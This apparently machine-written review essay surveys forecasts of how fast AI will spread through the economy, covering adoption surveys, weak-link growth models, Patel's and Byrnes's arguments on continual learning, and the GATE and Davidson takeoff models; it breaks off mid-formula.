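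In Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), Flight argues that commentators confuse accelerating AI capability with accelerating adoption. Even if AI improves itself recursively, firms won't necessarily put each generation to use faster than the last. He expects adoption to follow an S-curve, because integrating AI into a firm is costly and the last adopters gain the least. He cites survey data in which daily use of AI at work looked "unexpectedly stable".

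The note adds that the price of computing would slow automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than firms use now, and this demand would drive up the price. Firms would keep their workers wherever computing cost more. But high prices also fund new data centres and better chips, so how long the limit lasts depends on how quickly producers can expand supply.

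Citadel Securities also calls the elasticity of substitution the critical variable in its note, but it means how easily firms can replace workers with AI. Jones and Tonetti's σ measures how easily one task can replace another. In their model, AI can perfectly replace people in every task it can do at all, and growth is still slow because the tasks can't replace one another. Evidence that AI does a particular job as well as a person therefore doesn't by itself refute either the note or the model.

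Flight's main point is logically correct, and it is a reason not to infer growth forecasts directly from model performance. But it doesn't show that adoption will be slow. Showing that would take evidence about what stops firms from adopting AI and whether more capable AI could help them overcome it.

### Whether the weak links will last

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously people take weak links. Critics of the weak-link view doubt that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) will stay low, that production will keep needing the same tasks, and that people will have to do them.

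Elasticities usually rise when firms have time to adjust. If electricity becomes expensive, a factory can do little this month, but over ten years it can buy different machines. Estimates from past data may therefore understate how far firms could reorganise around very cheap AI. Even a moderate rise in the elasticity, σ, would make a large difference to GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's example of free cognitive work, GDP rises by 14% when σ is 0.25, 50% when it is 0.5, and 238% when it is 0.75. However, the share of American business income that goes to computers has been falling for about 25 years. Firms have had time to redesign a great deal over that period, but substitution still hasn't become easy enough to reverse the fall.

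New products can also remove the need for a slow task. Musicians can't play a quartet any faster than in Baumol's day, but a recording lets millions of people hear one performance. Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this by counting new ways of doing an old task as better machines. Their example is tilling the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Their main model leaves out entirely new goods, though they briefly explored a version that includes them and say it gave many of the same predictions.

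Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post replying to Citadel Securities, accepts that old institutions adopt AI slowly but suggests that small newcomers could overtake them and win their customers. Surveys would then show few workers relying on AI, even as the firms employing those few took a growing share of sales. The suggestion is tentative, and the post supports it with one anecdote about data graphics. It is more plausible for software than for hospitals, where a newcomer needs the same licences and nurses as everyone else.

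The most consequential objection is that AI will do the remaining tasks too. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some work for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building, or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger predicts that machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing at least 30% a year by 2040. The post puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040.

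This objection is more to the model's inputs than to the model itself. When machines can do every task, Jones and Tonetti's own equations produce explosive growth. The blogger's case depends on robots, where the evidence is weaker. Test results show AI rapidly catching up with people at cognitive work, but the post only asserts that the same will happen with physical work, where it sees mostly ordinary engineering problems left. If that is right, the weak links after 2030 will be things like energy supply. Conversable Economist, which is more cautious, makes the related point that AI can't create land or natural resources, so these would still limit growth even if the supply of workers no longer did.

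## The view that capable AI removes its own barriers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change the economy slowly, and so do many economists who stress weak links. Others think such capable AI is unlikely to have such slow effects. They think firms make shallow use of AI because today's models can't do what a new employee does, and that a model with that ability would spread at least as fast as firms can hire.

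Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues for this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He attributes the modest use of AI outside programming to the models themselves, which "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". Others say that technology takes a long time to diffuse, an explanation Patel calls "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He seems to have in mind people who think today's models are already close to human ability and so have to explain why firms get so little out of them.

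On this view, today's models are costly to fit into a firm because they learn little on the job. A system that learned as people do could train itself from the firm's records. The firm could then copy it, and competition would force other firms to follow.

### What today's models don't learn

Developers train a language model before releasing it, and it usually doesn't change while people use it. It can work from documents that a user supplies, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

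Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the model would need training on slides as that particular laboratory prepares them, and then more training for the next small task. People are valuable because nobody has to train them this way for every part of their job.

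Such training often isn't worth the money. In a hypothetical case where the task takes a technician two hours a week at $40 an hour, it costs the laboratory about $4,000 a year. A $60,000 custom model would take about 15 years to pay for itself, and the laboratory might change how it prepares slides long before then.

Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that most of this spending would be pointless if the companies expected models to pick up such skills at work soon. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, but thinks people underrate how much of a job depends on knowledge of one company. This evidence is only moderately strong, because a company that expected continual learning in three years would still need something to sell until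 then.

### The comparison with skilled immigrants

A system that could learn on the job would do most of the work of integrating itself into a firm. Patel imagines it reading all of a firm's Slack messages and shared files in minutes and picking up the skills of the firm's other AI workers.

He quotes Steven Byrnes, a physicist working on AI safety, who compares AGI to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. They join an economy immediately by looking for opportunities and learning what they need, without waiting for anyone to redesign the economy around them. Byrnes thinks AGI will be able to do the same. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar robots after very little practice. An AGI by this definition can integrate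 itself into the economy. Patel defines AGI more narrowly, as a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

Byrnes describes three views of how AI will be adapted to new uses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Those who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of development work for each new use. Many who expect language models to become AGI think AI systems will do that work instead. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, using the same kind of brain that others use for farming or accounting. He expects one AGI design to be equally flexible.

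The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether one compares AI to earlier technologies or to an immigrant. The blog post *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* guesses from the slow spread of farming and industry that the transition to AI will take decades. One commenter replied that decades would be right for a new technology, but that an educated, enterprising immigrant joins an economy within years, months or even weeks. The commenter added that no existing AI can do this.

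Which of the two precedents applies depends partly on whether AI is a tool for workers or a substitute for them. A publisher that gives its illustrators new software has to wait while they learn it. If it buys finished pictures from an AI system instead, it can switch by the next issue.

But "immediately" exaggerates how fast immigrants settle in. Many wait for work permits, and a surgeon who moves abroad may have to requalify before operating. People who find casual work within days can take years to find a job that uses their skills. Immigrants also arrive in a society that already has laws, insurance and professional bodies for human workers.

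### Copies and competitors

If a firm hires 200 claims handlers and each needs three months to learn the job, it pays for 50 person-years of learning. If the handlers were copies of an AI, one could learn the job and the other 199 could start with its knowledge. Patel adds that employers have trouble telling good candidates from bad ones, and that a bad hire is costly. A firm that already had a reliable AI worker could run another copy. He concludes that firms will find it much easier to bring in AI labour than to hire people, which they do all the time.

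Patel expects diminishing returns from this shared experience. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, and the next 1,000 would add less. Firms also have reasons to restrict sharing. A bank won't want an AI system's knowledge of its files to reach a competitor, so copies might share knowledge freely within a firm long before they share it between firms.

Patel leaves the role of competition between firms largely implicit. If one insurer used an AI system to handle claims at a tenth of the usual cost and cut its premiums, other insurers would have to adopt the same system or lose customers. Courts and public schools face much less of this pressure because their users can't easily go elsewhere.

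Patel cites AI companies' revenue as evidence that today's models fall short. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. He says actual revenue is four orders of magnitude below those wages, which exaggerates the gap. Revenue would then be only a few billion dollars a year, and even in late 2025 the gap was closer to a thousandfold. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability, because competition between AI companies, which Patel expects to stay fierce, could push the price of an AI worker far below the wage of the person it replaces.

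### The drop-in remote worker

Such a system is best known as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on like an employee who works from home. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularised the idea in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he self-published in June 2024. He has since started a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025), so he has a financial interest in how investors see AI.

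Aschenbrenner expected part of the progress to come from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using the intelligence it already has, for example by giving a chatbot tools. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought the result would be a substitute for a remote worker, not just a far smarter ChatGPT.

If he is right, adoption could speed up suddenly. A firm might spend three years fitting a series of chatbots into its procedures, with modest results, and then take on a system that needs no fitting. Its earlier experience would be a poor guide to how long the next step would take. An AI worker of this kind would be limited to remote work, though. It could take over a hospital's billing, but the hospital would still need nurses on the ward.

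The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy research institute, says that "some researchers" predict drop-in remote workers. It attributes the divergence in job forecasts to several uncertain factors, and lists progress in AI capabilities separately from the pace of diffusion. In Patel's view, the pace of diffusion depends largely on progress in capabilities.

### Fast diffusion does not mean early AGI

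Patel expects AGI "in the next decade or two", which is late by the standards of people who expect AI to spread fast. He thinks AI companies will probably release what they call continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. A version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum has a subtitle describing him as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

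Byrnes goes further and expects that language models will never become AGI. He thinks AGI will require a different kind of learning algorithm, which researchers will find in "probably 5–25 years" from 2025. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was plausible enough to take "extremely seriously". The three broadly agree that a real substitute for human workers would spread fast, but they disagree widely about when developers will build one.

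Faster diffusion can make up for a later arrival of AGI. If AGI arrives in 2040 and takes three years to spread, it transforms the economy by 2043, whereas if it arrives in 2030 and takes 20 years to spread, it does so by 2050.

Patel and Byrnes also disagree about how suddenly the change will come. Patel compares continual learning to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since. Partial continual learning would presumably bring partial adoption, and firms would have years to adjust. Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of algorithm does anything impressive, developers may need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Organisations would then have almost no time to prepare.

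The argument is hard to refute as long as people judge capability by adoption, because any delay can then be taken as proof of a missing capability. Patel says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It hasn't, and he concludes that his idea of what such work requires was too narrow. That may well be right, but someone who expects slow diffusion could conclude from the same facts that firms are slow to adopt AI.

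### What capability alone may not solve

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, points out that much of what makes an organisation function is unwritten. He cites research by Ruthanne Huising on teams assigned to map how their own companies worked. The teams found processes whose outputs nobody used and semi-official ways of getting things done. After seeing the finished map, one chief executive put his head on the table and said that things were even worse than he had imagined.

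Mollick's observation is a problem for the idea that an AI worker could learn a job by reading the firm's files, because the files may never mention the real procedure, such as ringing a particular person in accounts before sending the form. But new employees can't look this up either, and they learn it by asking and making mistakes. The observation therefore suggests that a system with human-like learning would need weeks among colleagues, rather than the minutes of reading Patel imagines, but it doesn't show that such a system would fail.

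Mollick also sees a way around the problem, which is to let an AI system find its own method. Developers have often got better results this way than by building in human knowledge. A firm's managers could say what a good sales report looks like, and developers could train an AI to produce one, however the firm's staff normally write theirs. In 2025 he left open whether this would work for organisations. It should work best where people can easily judge the result. A sales report is easier to rate than a meeting held mainly to keep a team on good terms.

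Even a system that learned every unwritten rule would need permission to act. The law may require a licensed person to sign a prescription, however good the machine's judgement is. Firms would also need to trust the system, and copying could make that trust harder to earn. A fault in a model is present in every copy, so it can do damage in more places than one bad employee could, and a careful firm might test an AI worker for longer than it would a person.

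Another objection, raised by a reader in the comments on Byrnes's economics post, is that scarce resources would hold back even very powerful AGI. Byrnes answered that people or AGIs would redesign products around any scarce part, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. He also noted that nature builds human-level computers, in the form of brains, from sugar, water and oxygen. The reader agreed that such problems can be solved but still expected electricity and chips to be a barrier, because the slowest input sets the pace and a major redesign requires some work to be done in sequence. Byrnes's next reply dealt with other points.

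Byrnes is confident partly because he also guesses that a human-level AGI could run, and even learn from scratch, on roughly one consumer graphics card. If he is right, the world may already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of AI workers. The reader's objection is much stronger if each worker needs a large share of a data centre.

Scarce computing power could also keep many jobs from being automated, even after AGI exists and firms are willing to use it. In *We Won't Be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that much of today's work may never be automated because computing power will be more valuable elsewhere (Fortune, April 2026). If a receptionist costs $25 an hour and the computing power needed to replace her could earn $100 an hour in fusion research, the owner of the computers would use them for fusion research and the receptionist would keep her job.

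### A test by model generation

If capability removes barriers, the time between a model's release and its deep use should shrink with each more capable generation. A researcher could test this in one occupation by measuring how long after release each generation takes to reach a set threshold, such as doing a quarter of the work. Lags of 36, 24 and 12 months for three successive generations would support Patel's view, while lags of 36, 35 and 34 months, despite large gains in ability, would suggest that organisations cause most of the delay.

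The result could mislead because firms that used one generation already have the contracts, security checks and trained staff for the next, so the lag can shrink even if the new model is no easier to integrate. It could also mislead because a new version may replace an old one before firms have made deep use of either. The fairest comparison is between firms that first adopted AI with different generations, with each firm's lag measured from the day it started.

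Even this would be a weak test of Patel's view until models get better at learning on the job, because his view is consistent with a constant lag across several generations that all lacked continual learning. But if models began to learn well from experience and first-time adopters still needed as long as before, his explanation would be hard to defend.

Programming is the natural place to look for early signs, and Patel exempts it from his complaint about missing value. Programmers can install a tool without rebuilding a department, most of the information it needs is in the code, and automatic tests catch many of its mistakes. In the trial that Frey cites, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. A year later, tools that could carry out whole programming tasks on their own were better received. In February 2026, a career programmer told Byrnes that he had started using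 them seriously a couple of weeks before and now hardly looked at his code. He found it faster to give an AI spoken instructions than to open a file he had written.

This fits the prediction of a shrinking lag, but only weakly supports it. The trial measured working time, while the programmer reported his own impression, and he could change his habits without asking anyone. Epoch AI's finding that developers switch to new Anthropic models within two months is more systematic, but it measures how fast existing users replace one model with another. Neither shows how quickly a whole company reorganises its software work. Outside programming, a telling case would be an insurer that had no previous AI system, handed most of its routine claims to a new model within months, and then changed its staffing and approval rules to match.

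## The view that physical investment sets the pace

Patel and Byrnes expect capable AI to spread about as fast as firms can hire. That could be true of work done on a computer, but a shipyard that hires a thousand AIs as engineers can design ships faster without having any more docks to build them in. People who take a middle position accept that AI may spread through mental work within a few years, but they expect later growth to depend on how fast the economy can build chips, power plants, factories and robots.

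### Growth from reinvested output

The simplest version of the argument needs one equation:

g = s·(Y/K) − δ

Capital is everything people have built to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and computers. Its growth rate is the share of output that goes into new capital, times the output per unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. If an economy reinvests half its output, each $100 of capital produces $40 a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, then capital grows at 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15, or 15% a year. At that rate it doubles in ln 2 / 0.15, or about 4.6 years. If AI doubles output to $80 a year for each $100 of capital, growth rises to 35% a year and capital doubles in about two years.

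These numbers are based on a higher saving rate than the world's, which is about 27% of output. At that rate, the first economy would take 12 years to double its capital instead of 4.6.

Real economies can't sustain such growth because they run short of workers. A builder who buys a second excavator but has only one driver gains little from it. In a standard model of production, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 27%. In the example, output per unit of capital would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.25, and growth from 15% to less than 8%. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, each round of investment adds labour as well as equipment, so output per unit of capital no longer has to fall. Growth can then continue until something else, such as land, runs short.

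### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025), a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, applies this idea to the world economy. It simulates a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The first step is spending on hardware and research. At the start of the simulation, each dollar of hardware performs about 10^18 calculations a year. Research on chips raises that number only for new purchases, while research on software also makes existing chips more useful. "Effective compute" is the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the software. At the starting rates of progress, 28% a year for hardware and 70% for software, the effective compute a dollar buys more than doubles each year.

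Some of this compute goes into training, and models trained with more compute can do more tasks. GATE's users choose how much training compute AI needs to do every task, and how far below that level it starts to take over new tasks. If the gap is 10,000-fold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training.

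The remaining compute runs the trained models as "digital workers". The number of digital workers on each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to match one person. GATE combines digital and human workers with a formula like Jones and Tonetti's, so tasks that AI can't yet do still limit the total. It then adds buildings and equipment to calculate output.

An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and investment, and the loop starts again. The planner wants households to consume as much as possible over the long run and, in the standard version, knows exactly how automation will unfold.

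### The price of building quickly

GATE includes adjustment costs, which make new capital more expensive the faster the economy adds it. These costs are much steeper for computing hardware than for other capital, because chip factories take roughly two years to build and depend on specialised equipment whose supply can't grow quickly. The table shows the average price of new capital implied by the default equations.

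| Capital added per year, as a share of the existing stock | Price of ordinary capital | Price of computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times normal | 1.3 times normal |
| 50% | 1.25 times normal | 3.75 times normal |
| 100% | 1.5 times normal | 10 times normal |

The reinvestment example shows roughly how much these adjustment costs slow growth. Without them, capital doubled in 4.6 years, or in 2.0 years once AI had doubled output per unit of capital. With GATE's costs for ordinary capital, these times rise to 5.2 and 2.4 years. If all capital were as hard to expand as computing hardware, they would be 8.2 and 4.2 years. Costs of this size can double the time that growth takes, but they don't prevent it.

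### GATE's results and its missing robots

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. It reaches 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50 and 70% of tasks. A second simulation adds three further frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive at around full automation. Both simulations include adjustment costs, so comparing them doesn't show how much those costs matter.

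The results depend partly on the assumption that weak links limit output only fairly mildly. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Potlogea and Ho reply that a large acceleration usually still occurs within the first five years, even under much stricter settings.

A more serious weakness is that GATE has no robots. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, including physical ones. In GATE, AI can lay bricks once it has had enough training. This is a large omission in a model meant to show how physical investment limits growth. GATE also does not represent electricity supply separately, and Erdil and colleagues say their adjustment costs may not fully capture it.

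The model also gives an implausibly high figure for investment. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and a planner who knows that AI will eventually do all their work will pay a great deal to make that happen sooner. If the planner instead thinks there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and developers capture only part of the value of their research, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than real investors spend.

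Potlogea and Ho think GATE's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true, and they accept that the model leaves out the time technology takes to spread. But they point out that it also leaves out faster progress in other technologies, which would raise growth, and that some AI researchers find it too conservative. They conclude that economists who are sure explosive growth won't happen and people who are sure it will are both overconfident.

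That conclusion is reasonable on whether growth could eventually become explosive, but less helpful on timing, because the omissions don't cancel out in each year. A lack of robots and slow adoption would hold growth down from the start, while faster progress in other technologies would take time to build up. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data as future work.

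### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published an earlier model of this kind in 2023. Epoch AI coded it and ran the simulations, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with AI well beyond human ability within another year. The three-year estimate is for AI's capability, so its spread through the economy would probably take longer.

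In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over the research that improves AI, so progress accelerates. In GATE, research depends only on how much the planner spends, so the model can't represent a sudden burst of software improvement in an otherwise normal economy, which is the case that worries Davidson and others most. But GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, while Davidson assumes how fast spending grows.

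Davidson's riskiest assumption is that enough computing power will let AI do any job. His median estimate of the training needed for AGI was about 10^36 calculations, roughly 20 billion times the largest training run that GATE assumes for the start of 2025. Nobody has evidence about what training on that scale would achieve. Trent Kannegieter reviewed the model and gave five arguments for expecting a later date, which Davidson encouraged him to publish. Davidson says his main conclusions hold even for people who reject his approach.

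GATE's agreement with Davidson's model is weak confirmation, because GATE takes the idea of a training gap from his work and the same organisation coded both models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that independent researchers test such models as critically as others test climate models. Language models largely drafted the report under human direction.

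### Robots and the industrial explosion

Davidson now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. There he has turned to what he calls an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories with little human labour. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases.

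In the first phase, AI directs human workers. A warehouse worker could repair a pump while an AI system watched through a headset camera and explained each step. This needs few new machines, so it could start soon after AI became good enough. In the second phase, robots and automated factories make copies of themselves. In the third, which is still speculative, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

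Forethought's argument for acceleration relies on Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost tends to fall by a similar percentage each time its total production doubles. Smarter AI might learn more than people do from each robot it built. If it learned ten times as much, the economy might reach a given speed with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. This would be a one-time gain, after which the usual pattern would resume.

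Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other goods each industry uses, to estimate how fast such an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. In an interview with Forethought, he argues that this would still take about a year even under heavy regulation.

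Doubling every year requires growth at a continuously compounded rate of 69% a year. Even if the economy reinvested all its output and lost only 5% of its capital a year, each $100 of capital would have to produce about $74 of output a year. In GATE's starting data for the world, $100 of capital produces about $24.

Part of the difference could come from leaving out capital that robots don't need. The world's capital includes homes and schools, which a robot economy wouldn't have to copy to grow. Factories could also run day and night. Binder adds that a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, since a warehouse built to last 50 years is a poor purchase if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten years. But capital that wears out sooner needs replacing sooner, which offsets some of the gain.

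Estimates based on current robot production are more cautious. Epoch AI examined past surges in demand, including mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine, and found that in the most comparable cases production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. A similar surge would make production of four-legged robots double every 5 to 8 months, and production of more established types every 10 to 16 months. These ranges imply current doubling times of about 11 and 22 months respectively. Production of humanoid robots, the type best suited to workplaces designed for people, is growing faster, but from such a small base that Epoch AI considers the trend less reliable.

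Construction time also limits how fast robot production can grow. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or as little as six months in the fastest cases, and more than two years in most Western countries. If a robot factory takes one year to build and then needs another year to produce the equipment for a second factory, the number of factories can double only every two years, however high demand is.

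Even rapid doubling takes time to have a large effect when it starts from a low level. If manufacturers made a million capable worker robots a year and doubled production annually, they would need ten years to reach a billion a year. If production doubled every six months, they would need five. An industrial explosion could therefore be under way for several years before most people noticed it in their own work.

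The economist Robin Hanson gives a historical reason not to dismiss annual doubling. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years since industrialisation. A change from 15 years to one would be smaller than either of the earlier jumps. But two jumps are very little evidence that a third is coming.

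Binder's weakest assumption is that robots will multiply soon after AI can do people's cognitive work. His replies to sceptics mostly concern what happens once robots are capable enough. He argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier and that competition makes it difficult for any country to choose slow growth. Davidson and MacAskill similarly ask whether authoritarian states would have an advantage, presumably because they can hold down consumption and override local objections to new factories. The estimate of annual doubling also depends on a separate assumption, that robots can match an electrician's dexterity in an old building.

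### Limits that more investment can't always remove

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, approaches the problem from the other side. He assumes that AI is already more capable than the best human experts and asks what would still slow it down. His list has five entries:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and concrete hardens at their own pace.
- **Missing data.** Physicists can't choose between some theories without measurements that nobody has made.
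- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human institutions.** Laws require clinical trials, for example, and people may refuse a technology that works.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation uses some energy.

Investment can reduce some delays. A second laboratory can run more experiments at the same time, and a new particle accelerator can supply missing data. But a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many laboratories there are. Models that measure everything in capital and computing power don't include delays of this kind.

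Such delays also limit the value of thinking faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world's response time may limit it. The steps that don't speed up would soon take up most of the time, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about faster AI research.

Amodei responds that these limits are strongest at first. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, such as a better measurement technique or a simulation that replaces an experiment, though physical laws will remain. He guesses that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that people alone would have made in 50 to 100. This is his judgement about one field, not a model's output. He gives no comparable figure for how long it would take to build the factories and power plants on which the industrial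 forecasts depend.

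## How fast AI is spreading now

The views described so far mostly concern AI systems that don't exist yet. Figures on today's use show how people and firms have responded to existing AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though they can't show how fast those future systems would spread.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. In 2025, Epoch AI judged it "very plausible" that AI had spread faster than almost all earlier technologies. A few months later, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". Reported use at large American firms had fallen, and the share of firms paying for AI had levelled off at about 40%. The share of adults who used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) every day at work had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year.

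### What American firms report

The most representative American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees and publishes new results every two weeks. Between November 2025 and early 2026, it added detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. These firms were larger than average and employed 32% of workers.

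Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Two thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still did. Bonney and colleagues report that 2% of firms cut jobs because of AI. This is probably 2% of the firms that use AI, because LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs* reports that 95.7% of those firms saw no change in employment.

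Only about 10% of the businesses responded. That still gave Bonney and colleagues some 117,000 answers, but a large sample doesn't remove the bias that arises if firms that use AI are more or less willing to respond than other firms.

Use has kept rising since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultancy's tracker of the Census data, shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Health care and social assistance started slightly above the average and grew faster, from 18.1% to 27.6%. The data count a clinic that uses AI only to answer routine emails the same as one that uses it for diagnosis, so this growth may not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

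Small firms took up AI later than large ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use among firms with fewer than 20 employees had not changed significantly up to May 2026. By October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 40.7% of those with 250 or more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison calculated these percentages from the bureau's files as averages over six surveys.

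Firms have also become better at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed (2026) describes a government working paper that compares firms' expected use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. This is modest evidence against the idea that firms adopt AI plans they can't carry out, at least when the plan is only to start using AI.

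### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys from the same months give much higher figures. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives found that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce.

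All three could be right. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 5 employees and one with 455, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. If a fifth of the large firm's staff use it themselves, 18% of workers do. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. In Allen's figures, only 0.9% of firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers.

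The wording of survey questions affects the reported rate almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked if a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used it only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the reported rate in manufacturing rose from about 5% to about 12%. Mint's figures for falling use at large firms came from the older, narrower question.

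The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has shown the new name caused this. Still, the drop in yes answers is weak evidence that use fell.

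Surveys of workers also disagree. In the first quarter of 2026, 43.4% of employed adults answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). In March, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) put the figure at 55%, but that survey covered AI in general and listed 11 tasks, such as writing and looking for technical help. Listing tasks reminds people of uses they had forgotten or hadn't thought of as AI.

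The highest figures for AI adoption usually come from unusual samples. The consultancy McKinsey found in mid-2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of small firms whose owners had all graduated from a Goldman Sachs training programme.

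### An S-curve through the Census figures

It is tempting to fit the logistic curve to these data and read off a date. The growth rate k follows from two observations, A1 and A2, and an assumed ceiling C:

k = [ln(A2/(C − A2)) − ln(A1/(C − A1))] / (t2 − t1)

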